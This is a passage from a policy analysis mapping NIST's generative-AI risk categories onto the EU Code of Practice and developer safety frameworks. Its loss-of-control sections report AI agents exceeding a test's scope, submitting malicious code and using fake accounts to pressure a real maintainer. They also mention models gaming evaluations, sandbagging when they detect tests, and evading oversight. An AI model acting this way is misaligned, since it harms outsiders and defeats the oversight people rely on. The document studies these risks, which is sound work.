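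The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot, but participants largely decided how long to use it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT left the average participant better or worse off. A stronger trial would randomly assign people to different amounts of use, including none, and follow them for more than a month.

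These results are useful for NIST's Human-AI Configuration category, which requires only evidence that a problem exists, but they are a weak basis for a capability threshold. Nothing in the trial suggests a level of model ability at which dependence begins, and product design and users' circumstances may matter more. A company could monitor hours of use or signs of distress, but those measure people's behaviour, not what a model can do.

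### Whether persuasion is a frontier risk

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a frontier risk in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy. It dropped the category in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached the "medium" level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them required solutions "at a systemic or societal level". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead rely on its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe interpreted the change similarly in Fortune (2025), suggesting that OpenAI might now address persuasion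 as a societal and regulatory issue.

The first reason follows from OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A rigged election is hard to measure in those terms, though it could change how a country is governed for years. OpenAI's reasoning therefore shows that persuasion falls outside the framework, but not that it is a minor risk. Someone who considers damage to democratic institutions severe in itself would reject the definition.

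The blogger thezvi called the inclusion of persuasion one of the strengths of OpenAI's earlier framework, and objected that OpenAI had not even kept it as a Research Category. The criticism is fair, since the Research Categories are meant for capabilities that fail OpenAI's five criteria. One of these categories, long-range autonomy, includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving an attacker what he needs. OpenAI thus accepts that persuading people can be a step towards a catastrophe, but it has no category for studying persuasion itself.

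The second reason has better evidence. If post-training and prompting matter more than size, a campaign could make a fairly ordinary model more persuasive after release, and tests of a developer's newest model would miss this. The finding also fits poorly with the Code, under which systemic risks are supposed to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Signatories must assess harmful manipulation anyway because the Commission specified it, but it might not have passed the screening that applies to other risks.

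OpenAI's proposed remedies are less convincing. OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops standards for recording where content came from, and it supports state laws on the subject. Such records could expose a forged video, but a voter may still find an argument persuasive while knowing that it came from a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived.

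Monitoring models after release, which OpenAI prefers in its Frontier Governance Framework, has an advantage in detecting influence operations, because each message may look harmless until an investigator sees hundreds of accounts posting similar ones. Monitoring does not help once people can download a model and run it on their own computers. Companies also need a workable definition of manipulation before they can detect it, and researchers have not agreed on one.

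The case for treating persuasion as a frontier risk rests more on possible future developments than on harm so far. Models become more persuasive as training compute increases, though slowly. Developers often train models on users' reactions, which can reward a model for telling people what they want to hear. Training a model on whether it convinced someone makes it even more persuasive. AI agents could also research a target, send them messages and buy them gifts over several weeks. Bengio and colleagues consider these developments plausible but say there is little evidence of how large their effects would be. They also list persuasion among the abilities that could help an AI system escape human control.

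Google accepts part of OpenAI's argument but keeps a threshold for manipulation. It gives two reasons against very costly security for the model's weights: manipulation would do harm more slowly than other misuse, and society could defend itself. It still recommends the same security level as for its CBRN and cyber thresholds. Google has also added lower "tracked" levels for CBRN and misalignment, to catch harm that is significant but not severe. It has no tracked level for manipulation, so a model could make political campaigns considerably more effective without reaching any level in the framework.

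Keeping an exploratory threshold seems the better choice while the evidence is so uncertain. It requires some testing by the developer, and it gives outsiders a series of results that would show whether models were becoming more persuasive. However, a threshold should not be the main protection, because the experiments suggest that much of the danger comes from what people do with a model after the developer has tested it. Against a campaign that uses a modest model, the better safeguards are likely to be monitoring by AI companies and social media platforms, and election rules that apply whatever software the campaign uses.

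A crosswalk needs two entries for OpenAI. Its Preparedness Framework has no counterpart to Information Integrity. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation, which overlaps with Information Integrity, but gives a narrower set of examples than the Code: influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It does not mention manipulation of individual high-stakes decision-makers. OpenAI says it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three specified risks but not for this one, so the entry should read "listed, with no risk tiers".

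## Where NIST's list is broader

The remaining seven NIST categories mostly cover harms that already occur in ordinary AI use, such as leaked personal data, hateful text and copied work. None matches any of the Code's four specified systemic risks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set no thresholds for them in their frontier safety frameworks. Five appear among the examples in the Code's Appendix 1.1, which makes them candidates for screening (marked "candidate" in the table below). The other two, Intellectual Property and Value Chain and Component Integration, correspond to the Code's chapters on copyright and transparency.

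| NIST category | Safety and Security chapter | Other chapters of the Code | Main EU laws outside the Code | Safety Report (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Candidate | Question about illegal content in training data | Digital Services Act | Overlaps slightly with AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Data Privacy | Candidate | Question about personal data in training data | General Data Protection Regulation | None |
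| Environmental Impacts | Candidate | Figures for training energy and computing | Energy Efficiency Directive | None |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Bias: candidate and risk source. Homogenization: none | Question about bias in training data | Equality directives; AI Act rules on high-risk systems | None |
| Intellectual Property | None | Broader than the Copyright chapter | Copyright and trade secrets directives | None |
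| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Candidate | Question about abusive images in training data | AI Act ban of December 2026 | Overlaps with AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | None | Overlaps with the Transparency chapter | AI Act rules on high-risk systems | None |

For privacy, bias, the environment and copyright, a crosswalk can cite the 2025 Safety Report instead.

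### Violent, hateful and abusive content

NIST's Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content category ranges from incitement to advice on self-harm. Appendix 1.1 of the Code covers nearly the same subject. It mentions illegal, violent, hateful and radicalising content, and separately lists public mental health, which would cover much of the harm from advice on self-harm. However, the Code only requires developers to consider this risk, and many will probably screen it out because much weaker models can also write hateful text.

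The harm can still be grave. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's assessment of nine AI developers, OpenAI and Google face a growing number of wrongful-death claims. The claimants allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. The number of lawsuits does not measure how often chatbots give such answers.

NIST noted in 2024 that users disclose mental health problems to chatbots, and that people in distress react badly to unhelpful replies. Making a chatbot refuse every question about suicide would therefore not remove the risk, and a company that tests only for refusals could miss part of it.

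In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content. The law is better suited to a hateful image that thousands of people share than to advice a chatbot gives in a private conversation, unless regulators treat the chatbot itself as a large platform or search engine.

#### Sexual imagery

NIST's Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content category covers harmful imagery, including synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and intimate images of adults made without their consent. NIST cites a report of hundreds of known CSAM images in several commonly used training datasets. Increasingly capable models can produce such images even if the training data is cleaned. Images that resemble no real child still do harm, because they take up time investigators could spend finding real victims.

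The European Commission names both kinds of imagery in Appendix 1.1. Its *Model Documentation Form*, part of the Transparency chapter, also requires developers to describe any methods they used to detect such material in their training data. A developer that used none can say so.

Bengio and colleagues write that the misuse of AI for blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of these harms remain limited. Their chapter also covers scams and fraud, so it overlaps only partly with NIST's category.

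EU legislators have gone further than any of the four lists by banning AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate content showing an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban is in an amendment to the AI Act, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

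The ban covers "nudifier" apps, which are designed to undress people in photographs. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also covers other systems if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible because they lack reasonable and effective safeguards. A general image generator that produced these images on request would probably be covered even if its terms of use prohibited them.

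Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, compared with at most €300 million for neglecting its duties on systemic risk. The EU therefore sets a much higher maximum fine for a harm that most frontier safety frameworks don't mention than for the four risks at the centre of the Code.

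The ban and NIST's category partly overlap. The ban includes audio, while NIST's definition refers only to imagery. NIST's category also includes degrading images that are not sexual.

### Personal data and discrimination

A model can expose personal data without a database breach. It may memorise details that appear in only a few training examples and repeat them in response to an attacker's prompt. It may also combine scattered facts to infer something a person never disclosed, such as an illness. NIST adds that most developers do not disclose their specific data sources, so people often cannot find out whether a model was trained on information about them.

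The phrase "privacy and the protection of personal data" in Appendix 1.1 of the Code closely matches NIST's Data Privacy category in subject. In the documentation form, the Commission also asks developers what methods, if any, they used to detect personal data whose presence in the training set would lead to unlawful processing.

Most of the EU's privacy protection comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle personal data. It applies whatever the model's size or ability, even if a developer decides that a privacy harm is not a systemic risk because weaker models cause it too.

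#### Bias

NIST's Harmful Bias or Homogenization category combines two problems. The first is discrimination and uneven performance. NIST reports that image generators asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges showed too few women, people from racial minorities and people with disabilities. Language models may also perform worse in languages other than English. If a clinic trusts a model equally in every language, patients who speak a language the model handles poorly could end up worse off than if the clinic had used no AI.

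Appendix 1.1 of the Code gives non-discrimination as an example, so a developer must consider discrimination as a possible risk. Appendix 1.3 also lists "discriminatory bias" as a tendency of models that can give rise to other systemic risks. A developer that screens out discrimination as a separate risk may therefore still have to examine bias when it analyses another risk. Harmful manipulation is the clearest case, because the Commission's definition mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics. For example, a model that picked out elderly voters and used more aggressive arguments on them would combine bias with manipulation.

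EU equality directives already prohibit discrimination at work, whether or not the employer uses AI. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many that help employers choose staff or lenders judge borrowers. Orrick reports that the 2026 amendments delayed these duties for systems in sensitive uses like these from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the duties start on 2 August 2028. A crosswalk that cites the high-risk rules for bias should therefore mark them as not yet in force.

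The same amendments deal with a conflict between privacy and fairness. A company that wants to know whether its model treats ethnic groups equally may need data on people's ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strongly. Previously, the Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a specific legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The amendments extend this basis to other AI systems and models if the use is strictly necessary, but they don't require companies to look for bias. Companies that use the sensitive data must first consider synthetic or less sensitive alternatives, and they must restrict access to it, limit sharing and delete it in good time.

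This conflict is a reason to read the rows of a crosswalk together. A privacy team that refuses all access to sensitive data may prevent its colleagues from finding discrimination, while a fairness team that collects too much of that data creates a new privacy risk.

#### Homogenization

The second half of NIST's category concerns outputs becoming too similar. One cause is that many organisations rely on the same few models. Suppose three employers use different screening tools, and each tool wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the errors are independent, one good applicant in a thousand is rejected by all three employers. If the employers share one equally accurate tool that makes the same errors each time, the figure rises to one in ten.

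NIST warns of "algorithmic monoculture" and of model collapse, in which rarer kinds of data disappear from the results when developers train new models too heavily on the output of older ones.

Homogenization has no direct counterpart in the Code, the 2026 Safety Report or the main developers' frameworks. The nearest item in the Code is the number of businesses and people who use a model, which the Commission lists as a source of systemic risk. That number could help a developer estimate how widely a shared error would spread, but it does not describe the error. A crosswalk should put bias and homogenization, which NIST combines in one category, in separate rows, because a single match for bias would hide the gap.

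### What the Copyright chapter requires

NIST's Intellectual Property category covers trademarks, plagiarism and trade secrets as well as copyright. Its description of the copyright risk refers to fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. NIST notes that lawyers were still debating how copyright applies to output that resembles a protected work without strictly copying it, and that similar debates existed about imitating a person's likeness or voice.

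The Code's Copyright chapter has a narrower subject but far more specific instructions. The European Commission explains that EU copyright law requires prior consent, with exceptions. One exception covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. It applies only if the company has lawful access to the work and the owner has not reserved the right to this use.

Suppose a newspaper keeps its articles behind a paywall and uses its robots.txt file, in which website owners give instructions to automated visitors, to exclude AI developers. A developer that signs the Copyright chapter takes on these duties:

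- **Measure 1.1:** It must keep a copyright policy in a single document and assign staff to carry it out.
- **Measure 1.2:** Its crawlers (programs that collect web pages) must not get round the paywall. They must also avoid websites that EU courts or public authorities recognise as persistent infringers on a commercial scale, where pirated copies of the articles might appear.
- **Measure 1.3:** Its crawlers must follow the robots.txt instructions and other suitable machine-readable signals that reserve rights.
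- **Measure 1.4:** It must use proportionate technical safeguards to stop the model from reproducing the articles unlawfully, and prohibit infringing uses in its terms.
- **Measure 1.5:** It must name a contact for the newspaper and deal with well-founded complaints within a reasonable time.

These duties leave a gap for data that somebody else has collected. Measures 1.2 and 1.3 concern crawlers run by the developer or on its behalf. If an unrelated company had scraped the newspaper years ago and sold the developer the dataset, the crawler rules would not cover the purchase, although copyright law would still apply. The documentation form partly fills the gap, since the developer must describe how it obtained the rights to third-party data unless it has already published that information.

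Following the chapter shows only that the developer has the copyright policy the AI Act requires. The Commission says in the first recital that following the chapter does not amount to compliance with copyright law, so a court could still find that the developer had infringed the newspaper's rights.

NIST's intellectual property category is broader than the Copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The chapter doesn't cover trademarks or trade secrets, and trade secrets have their own EU directive. A crosswalk entry linking the two should also name the developer, because some developers did not sign the chapter. xAI is one of them, so its entry should cite the AI Act itself.

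### What the Transparency chapter asks about energy

NIST's Environmental Impacts category covers the effects of both training and using a model. A developer that has screened out training emissions under the Safety and Security chapter must still document some figures for the Transparency chapter.

In the form, the Commission asks for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures. The developer must also explain how it measured or estimated the amount. If it cannot estimate the amount because a computing or hardware supplier has withheld critical information, it may enter "N/A", but it should disclose what kind of information is missing.

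For the model's use after release, the Commission asks the developer to report the number of arithmetic operations in a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a language model handles), rather than the energy used. To work out how much electricity a model consumes in a year, regulators would also need to know how efficient the hardware was and how much customers used the model.

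Even a precise energy figure measures only part of NIST's category. A megawatt-hour from a coal-fired power station causes far more emissions than one from a wind farm, and the form has no fields for carbon emissions or water. NIST also notes that smaller versions of a trained model can reduce the impact of each use, although making them takes energy too. The chapter sets no limit on energy use, so the best description of the relation is "broader, with a reporting duty only".

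The form lists training energy as information for the AI Office and national authorities, not for companies that build products on the model. The authorities and the AI Office receive it only when the AI Office requests it. The Commission encourages developers to consider publishing their documentation but does not require it. A hospital that wants a figure for its own register will therefore have to ask its supplier.

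The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of larger data centres to report on their energy performance. Those reports cover whole data centres, which may run thousands of programs, so they do not show how much energy one model used.

### Suppliers and components

Value Chain and Component Integration covers datasets, models and software that an organisation gets from others and cannot properly trace or check. NIST gives the example of test datasets with wrong labels. A company could choose the wrong model because it scored well on such a test, then build a product on it. If the product fails, it may be hard to tell which of its many components caused the problem.

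The closest counterpart is the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*. Developers who sign it must give information about their model to "downstream providers", meaning companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. This includes the types of training data, any earlier model it is based on, and the acceptable use policy. If a downstream provider needs further details to understand the model's abilities and limits, the developer must normally supply them within 14 days. Developers must also keep old versions of the documentation for 10 years after a model goes on the market.

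NIST's advice is mostly for buyers, who should vet suppliers, keep a list of approved ones, negotiate contracts that allow checks, and plan a fallback in case a component fails. The Commission instead places duties on the seller. A buyer following NIST's advice can use the Transparency chapter to see some of the information that a supplier should already have.

The pair only overlaps, however, for several reasons:

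- The Transparency chapter covers general-purpose models, while NIST also includes datasets, software libraries and other components.
- A hospital that simply uses a finished chatbot is not a downstream provider, so the chapter gives it no direct right to the documentation.
- Downstream providers do not automatically receive the answers about bias, illegal content or how the developer obtained its data.
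- The documentation duties exempt many free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

The exemption matters because many organisations build on free components. The AI Act's high-risk rules will help in some cases because they require written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and many of its suppliers. The 2026 amendments also delayed those rules.

### What developers do outside their frontier frameworks

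Developers also address harms in documents other than their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, for example, covers hateful content in its usage policy, so not finding it in the company's framework would show little about how Anthropic handles it.

Usage policies restrict what customers may do with a product. They commonly prohibit CSAM, harassment and the misuse of personal data. Under the Transparency chapter, a developer that has no such policy must say so.

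**Model specifications**, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describe how a company wants its model to behave, for example when a user asks for private information about a neighbour. Measure 7.1 of the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to give the AI Office a specification for each model with systemic risk. The specification must include the model's principles, the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, meaning the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. A rule about hateful content can therefore reach the AI Office even if hateful content isn't on the company's list of systemic risks.

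**System cards** report test results when a company releases a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, for example, reported tests on bias and child safety. A system card is usually the best evidence of what a company did, because the other three kinds of document mostly describe what it intends or forbids.

In April 2024, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a separate commitment to child-safety principles from the child-protection organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. Among other things, they agreed to guard their training data against abuse material.

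These documents seldom contain anything like a capability threshold, so a bad result on a bias test may have no fixed consequence. Usage policies also put much of the responsibility on the user, and a company can usually change them at will.

#### Comparing the grades

The Future of Life Institute's index allows a comparison of the two kinds of work. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026. One part, Current Harms, covers subjects including safety benchmarks, user privacy, watermarking and incident handling. Another part grades the companies' safety frameworks.

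| Company | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, but both received better grades for current harms than Meta and xAI, which have each published one. Whether a company has published a framework is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles those harms.

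The grades are only a rough guide to NIST's seven categories. Current Harms also includes military use, and none of its nine indicators is specifically about copyright or the environment. The panel's members weighed the evidence using their own judgement, so small differences between grades mean little.

No company scored above B- for current harms. Developers address many of these subjects outside their frameworks, but a crosswalk should not imply that they do so adequately.

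### Whether a long list is better than a short one

The best argument for NIST's broader list is that these harms already hurt people, including in organisations that use AI but don't develop it. A school could easily expose a pupil's records, or discover that pupils have used an app to make sexual images of a classmate. A risk register listing only the Code's four specified risks would leave the school unprepared for both.

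Supporters of a short list worry that a longer one would divide developers' attention, since the Code requires them to fully assess every systemic risk they identify. Adding just the five NIST categories that appear in Appendix 1.1 would raise the minimum from four risks to nine. Few people can run a good test for biological weapons, and data protection authorities already have years of experience with privacy.

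The institute's grades offer little evidence that companies must choose between the two kinds of work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the three best grades in both columns. But they also have more money and staff than most of the others, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if a company had to divide a fixed budget among more risks.

Many everyday harms are easier to measure than the frontier risks, which weakens a second argument for a short list, that some everyday harms are hard to measure. Researchers can count how often a model reveals an email address or produces a forbidden image, and they can measure electricity use with a meter. Other harms are harder to assess. NIST acknowledges that it can be difficult to choose a baseline for judging whether a difference between groups is harmful. But if measurability decided what belonged on a list, privacy would belong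 there before manipulation, for which OpenAI has published no risk tiers.

Severity is a much stronger argument. A developer may have only one chance, before making a model public, to stop it from helping someone release a pathogen. If an image generator draws nearly every judge as a man, the company can correct it after release, and withdrawing the whole model in the meantime would be excessive. The argument is weaker for sexual imagery, because nobody can reliably recall an image that has spread online and each victim may suffer for years.

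How long a risk list should be therefore depends on what happens when a risk is listed. If a listed risk can stop a release, the list should be short enough for the developer to investigate every item thoroughly. The actions in NIST's Profile are voluntary, and an organisation can quickly set aside a category that does not concern it, so including one too many does little harm.

The Code's short list also relies on other EU laws. In a recital, the Commission describes these laws as complementing the Safety and Security chapter. The GDPR, the copyright directives and the new ban on sexual imagery cover much of what the four specified risks omit. A government that copied the four risks without comparable laws would protect its citizens far less than the EU does. The same would be true of a multinational company that used the four as its only risk list worldwide.

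If the frontier framework column is blank for any of these seven categories, the mapper should check the company's usage policy, model specification and latest system card, and then the law of the country concerned. If the usage policy covers the category, the entry can read "No threshold in the frontier framework; see the usage policy." The mapper should enter "Not addressed" only after checking the other documents and finding nothing there either.

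## Frontier risks that NIST's list leaves out

NIST has no category for humans losing control of an AI system, AI disrupting the labour market, or AI concentrating power. Loss of control is the most serious omission, because every signatory of the Code's Safety and Security chapter must assess it and the leading developers set thresholds for at least part of it. In October 2026 NIST co-wrote separate guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions, but it leaves the Profile's twelve categories unchanged.

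### How the other lists define loss of control

In the Code, the European Commission says loss of control occurs when humans can no longer "reliably" direct, modify or shut down a model. This covers more than a model escaping permanently. An AI agent that stopped on command only nine times out of ten would also qualify.

The Commission also says the risk may emerge from developments such as misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, power-seeking, and AI systems that create or improve other AI systems on their own.

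In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues explain how a model can become misaligned without anyone intending it. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. Sometimes a model learns the wrong thing from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

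Bengio and colleagues also say that the danger depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A hospital chatbot that only answers questions about visiting hours has few opportunities to do harm, but the same model could do a great deal of harm if it could change prescriptions. The hospital decides the model's access and permissions, even though it cannot alter the model's tendencies. Organisations that only use AI can therefore also reduce the risk of loss of control, which weakens the case for leaving it out of a general guide such as the Profile.

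Developers usually treat automated AI research as one risk and autonomy or misalignment as another. None of the risks in this table has a counterpart among NIST's twelve categories.

| Document | Automated AI research | Autonomy or misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| The Code (2025) | A possible origin of loss of control | Part of a specified systemic risk, loss of control |
| Safety Report (2026) | Could accelerate loss of control | Chapter on loss of control |
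| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" thresholds | Research Categories, without thresholds |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | No separate category | Three tiers for loss of control |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Threshold | Threshold |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Threshold | Threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings |

OpenAI measures a model's effect on AI research against the company's own pace of work in 2024. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. One of Google DeepMind's tests is whether a model could fully automate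 the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

A model that passes these tests may still be under human control, since a company could automate its research and supervise it closely. An agent could also exceed its instructions without being good at research. A crosswalk should therefore record automated research as a source of risk, as the Commission does, rather than as another name for loss of control. The two are connected because faster research leaves people less time to examine each new model, and because the AI systems doing the research would be working on their own successors.

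### Sources of the risk that NIST does not name

Appendix 1.3 of the Code is the most detailed list of sources of systemic risk. The Commission names 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies, and 13 features of a model or the circumstances of its use. The table compares those most relevant to loss of control with NIST's Profile.

| Source in Appendix 1.3 | Type | Treatment in the NIST Profile |
|---|---|---|
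| Evading human oversight | Capability | Not named |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | Capability | Not named |
| Knowing that an evaluation is under way | Capability | Not named |
| Automating AI research | Capability | Not named |
| Power-seeking, or harmful resistance to changes in goals | Tendency | Not named |
| Colluding with other AI systems | Tendency | Not named |
| Misalignment with human intent | Tendency | Mentioned only, as "misalignment between systems and users" |
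| Deceiving people | Capability and tendency | Mentioned only, in the entry on Confabulation |
| Operating autonomously | Capability | Mentioned only, in a list of security threats |
| Level of human oversight | Circumstance of use | Part of a suggested inventory of AI systems |
| Vulnerability to theft of the model | Circumstance of use | Part of Information Security |

NIST covers fairly thoroughly what outsiders do to a model and what users do with it, but it says very little about a model acting against its operators' wishes. Most of the risk sources it does not name are of this kind.

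NIST warns in the Profile that laboratory results may not carry over to real use because the two settings differ, for example in the great variety of ways people use generative AI. Test results may also be misleading if a model detects that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms, a possibility the European Commission includes in its definition of deception.

The two problems need different remedies. Suppose a company tests a model on 50 tasks and then adds 500 more. The extra tasks help if the original 50 were unrepresentative, but they may not help at all if the model recognises every task as a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish between tests and ordinary use more often than before, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

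### Partial substitutes in the Profile

Several of NIST's suggested actions would still be useful if an AI system began to act outside its instructions. NIST advises organisations to:

- plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk
- make sure they can deactivate their systems when necessary
- set criteria for deactivation and review them regularly
- decide who must hear about an incident, and how to explain a shutdown to the people it affects
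- record who is responsible for human oversight of each system
- document the occasions on which people or other systems override an AI system's decisions.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers, and the agent starts changing systems unrelated to its task. Many companies would not know who was responsible for the agent, when to switch it off or whom to tell, but a company that had followed this advice would.

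However, the advice assumes that somebody notices the problem and that switching the agent off works. In a serious loss of control, at least one of those assumptions would be false. NIST does not suggest testing whether a model would hide its actions or resist deactivation. It does recommend interpretability methods, which examine how a model reaches its outputs, to check that decisions match the system's intended purpose. This recommendation comes closest to the developers' work on misalignment, but NIST links it to bias and information integrity.

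The actions on deactivation are also hard to find by category. NIST tags each action with the risk categories it addresses, and it tags most of the deactivation actions as Information Security. A reader who looked under Human-AI Configuration, which seems the natural place, would find the plan for explaining a shutdown but not the criteria for ordering one.

Human-AI Configuration doesn't match loss of control, because it concerns how users relate to a system, not what the system does. Over-reliance could contribute to a loss of control, because people who trust a system may stop checking it, but it isn't the same risk. The NIST column should read "None" for loss of control, with a note that the Profile contains related actions.

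### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

NIST wrote the Profile when there was little evidence of AI systems acting against their operators' intentions outside simple experiments. According to Bengio and colleagues, capabilities that could undermine human control improved in test environments during 2025. Some models found ways to score well without doing the task properly and learned to obscure their plans for doing so.

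In 2026, at least two tests went wrong and affected outsiders. In one, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. The other took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models.

#### The July 2026 incident

AISI had given several models a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving the testing system. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the institute then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found ten in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action aimed at real people or organisations.

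In the most severe case, which AISI (2026) describes as an attempted supply-chain attack, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

*OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) names both companies, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

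Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. If the company and the institute were counting the same runs, the other models did so in only one of 79. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic called the behaviour towards the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty". The 21% figure comes from one hacking exercise under unusual conditions and is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

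To find out why the model had acted as it did, AISI recreated the exercise in a simulation and studied the model's reasoning (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

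#### The sceptical reading

A sceptic could reasonably call this a failure of laboratory security. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Hacking was part of the agents' task, and some of them pursued it too aggressively, which is very different from seeking power for themselves or refusing to stop.

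The follow-up experiments are also limited because the people in the recreated exercise really were simulated. The model may have had bad reasons for believing this, but the belief was true, so the experiments cannot fully establish how the model would behave towards real people.

The 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues gives the sceptics some support. It says that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", that there is not enough evidence to determine how today's capabilities and tendencies will develop, and that researchers lack detailed accounts of how a loss of control would come about. However, the report appeared in February, five months before the incident at AISI.

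The sceptics are right that none of this comes close to a permanent loss of control, but they are less convincing when they excuse the model because it believed it was in a simulation. The maintainer in the original exercise was real, and an agent that attacks whenever it wrongly decides that its target is fake could do the same in ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If evaluators dismissed every such case, almost no test could count against a model that suspected it was being tested.

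Poor security and poor alignment can also both be to blame. Better security would have kept the agents from reaching the maintainer, and a better-aligned model would have left the maintainer alone even with the connection open. AISI takes this view and has worked on both its test environment and the reasons for the model's behaviour.

### Whether NIST's evidence rule would now admit it

Whether loss of control would now pass NIST's rule against speculative risks depends on how broadly NIST words the category.

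The rule would still exclude a category called "permanent escape from human control", because nobody has observed such an event. It would easily allow one called "significant actions by AI agents that nobody instructed", since such actions have occurred and affected outsiders, and researchers have reproduced similar behaviour in several models. The lack of lasting damage from the incident at AISI would not matter, because the rule sets no minimum size for a harm.

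NIST admitted CBRN weapons in 2024 on weaker evidence than this, so consistency alone would justify adding uninstructed actions to the list.

With the narrower wording, a company might record a few minor incidents, fix each one, and never ask what would happen if a much more capable agent behaved the same way. NIST could address this in the category's description by separating what researchers have observed from what they fear, as it already does for CBRN weapons.

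### NIST's guidance on control incidents

NIST has since dealt with the subject outside the Profile. In October 2026, it published voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, defines an "SI control incident" ("SI" is the federal term for AI).

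An event has to meet three conditions to count as an SI control incident:

- One or more AI agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an attacker instructed them to take those actions.
- The actions compromise rules or controls that the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the task or ensure human oversight.

A control incident need not harm anyone outside the organisation. The agencies also define a near-miss, in which there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but none happened. If a security control blocked an agent's attempt to reach a forbidden system, that would probably be a near-miss. The July incident at AISI appears to be a full control incident, because the agent went well beyond its exercise and contacted a real person, even though its attack failed.

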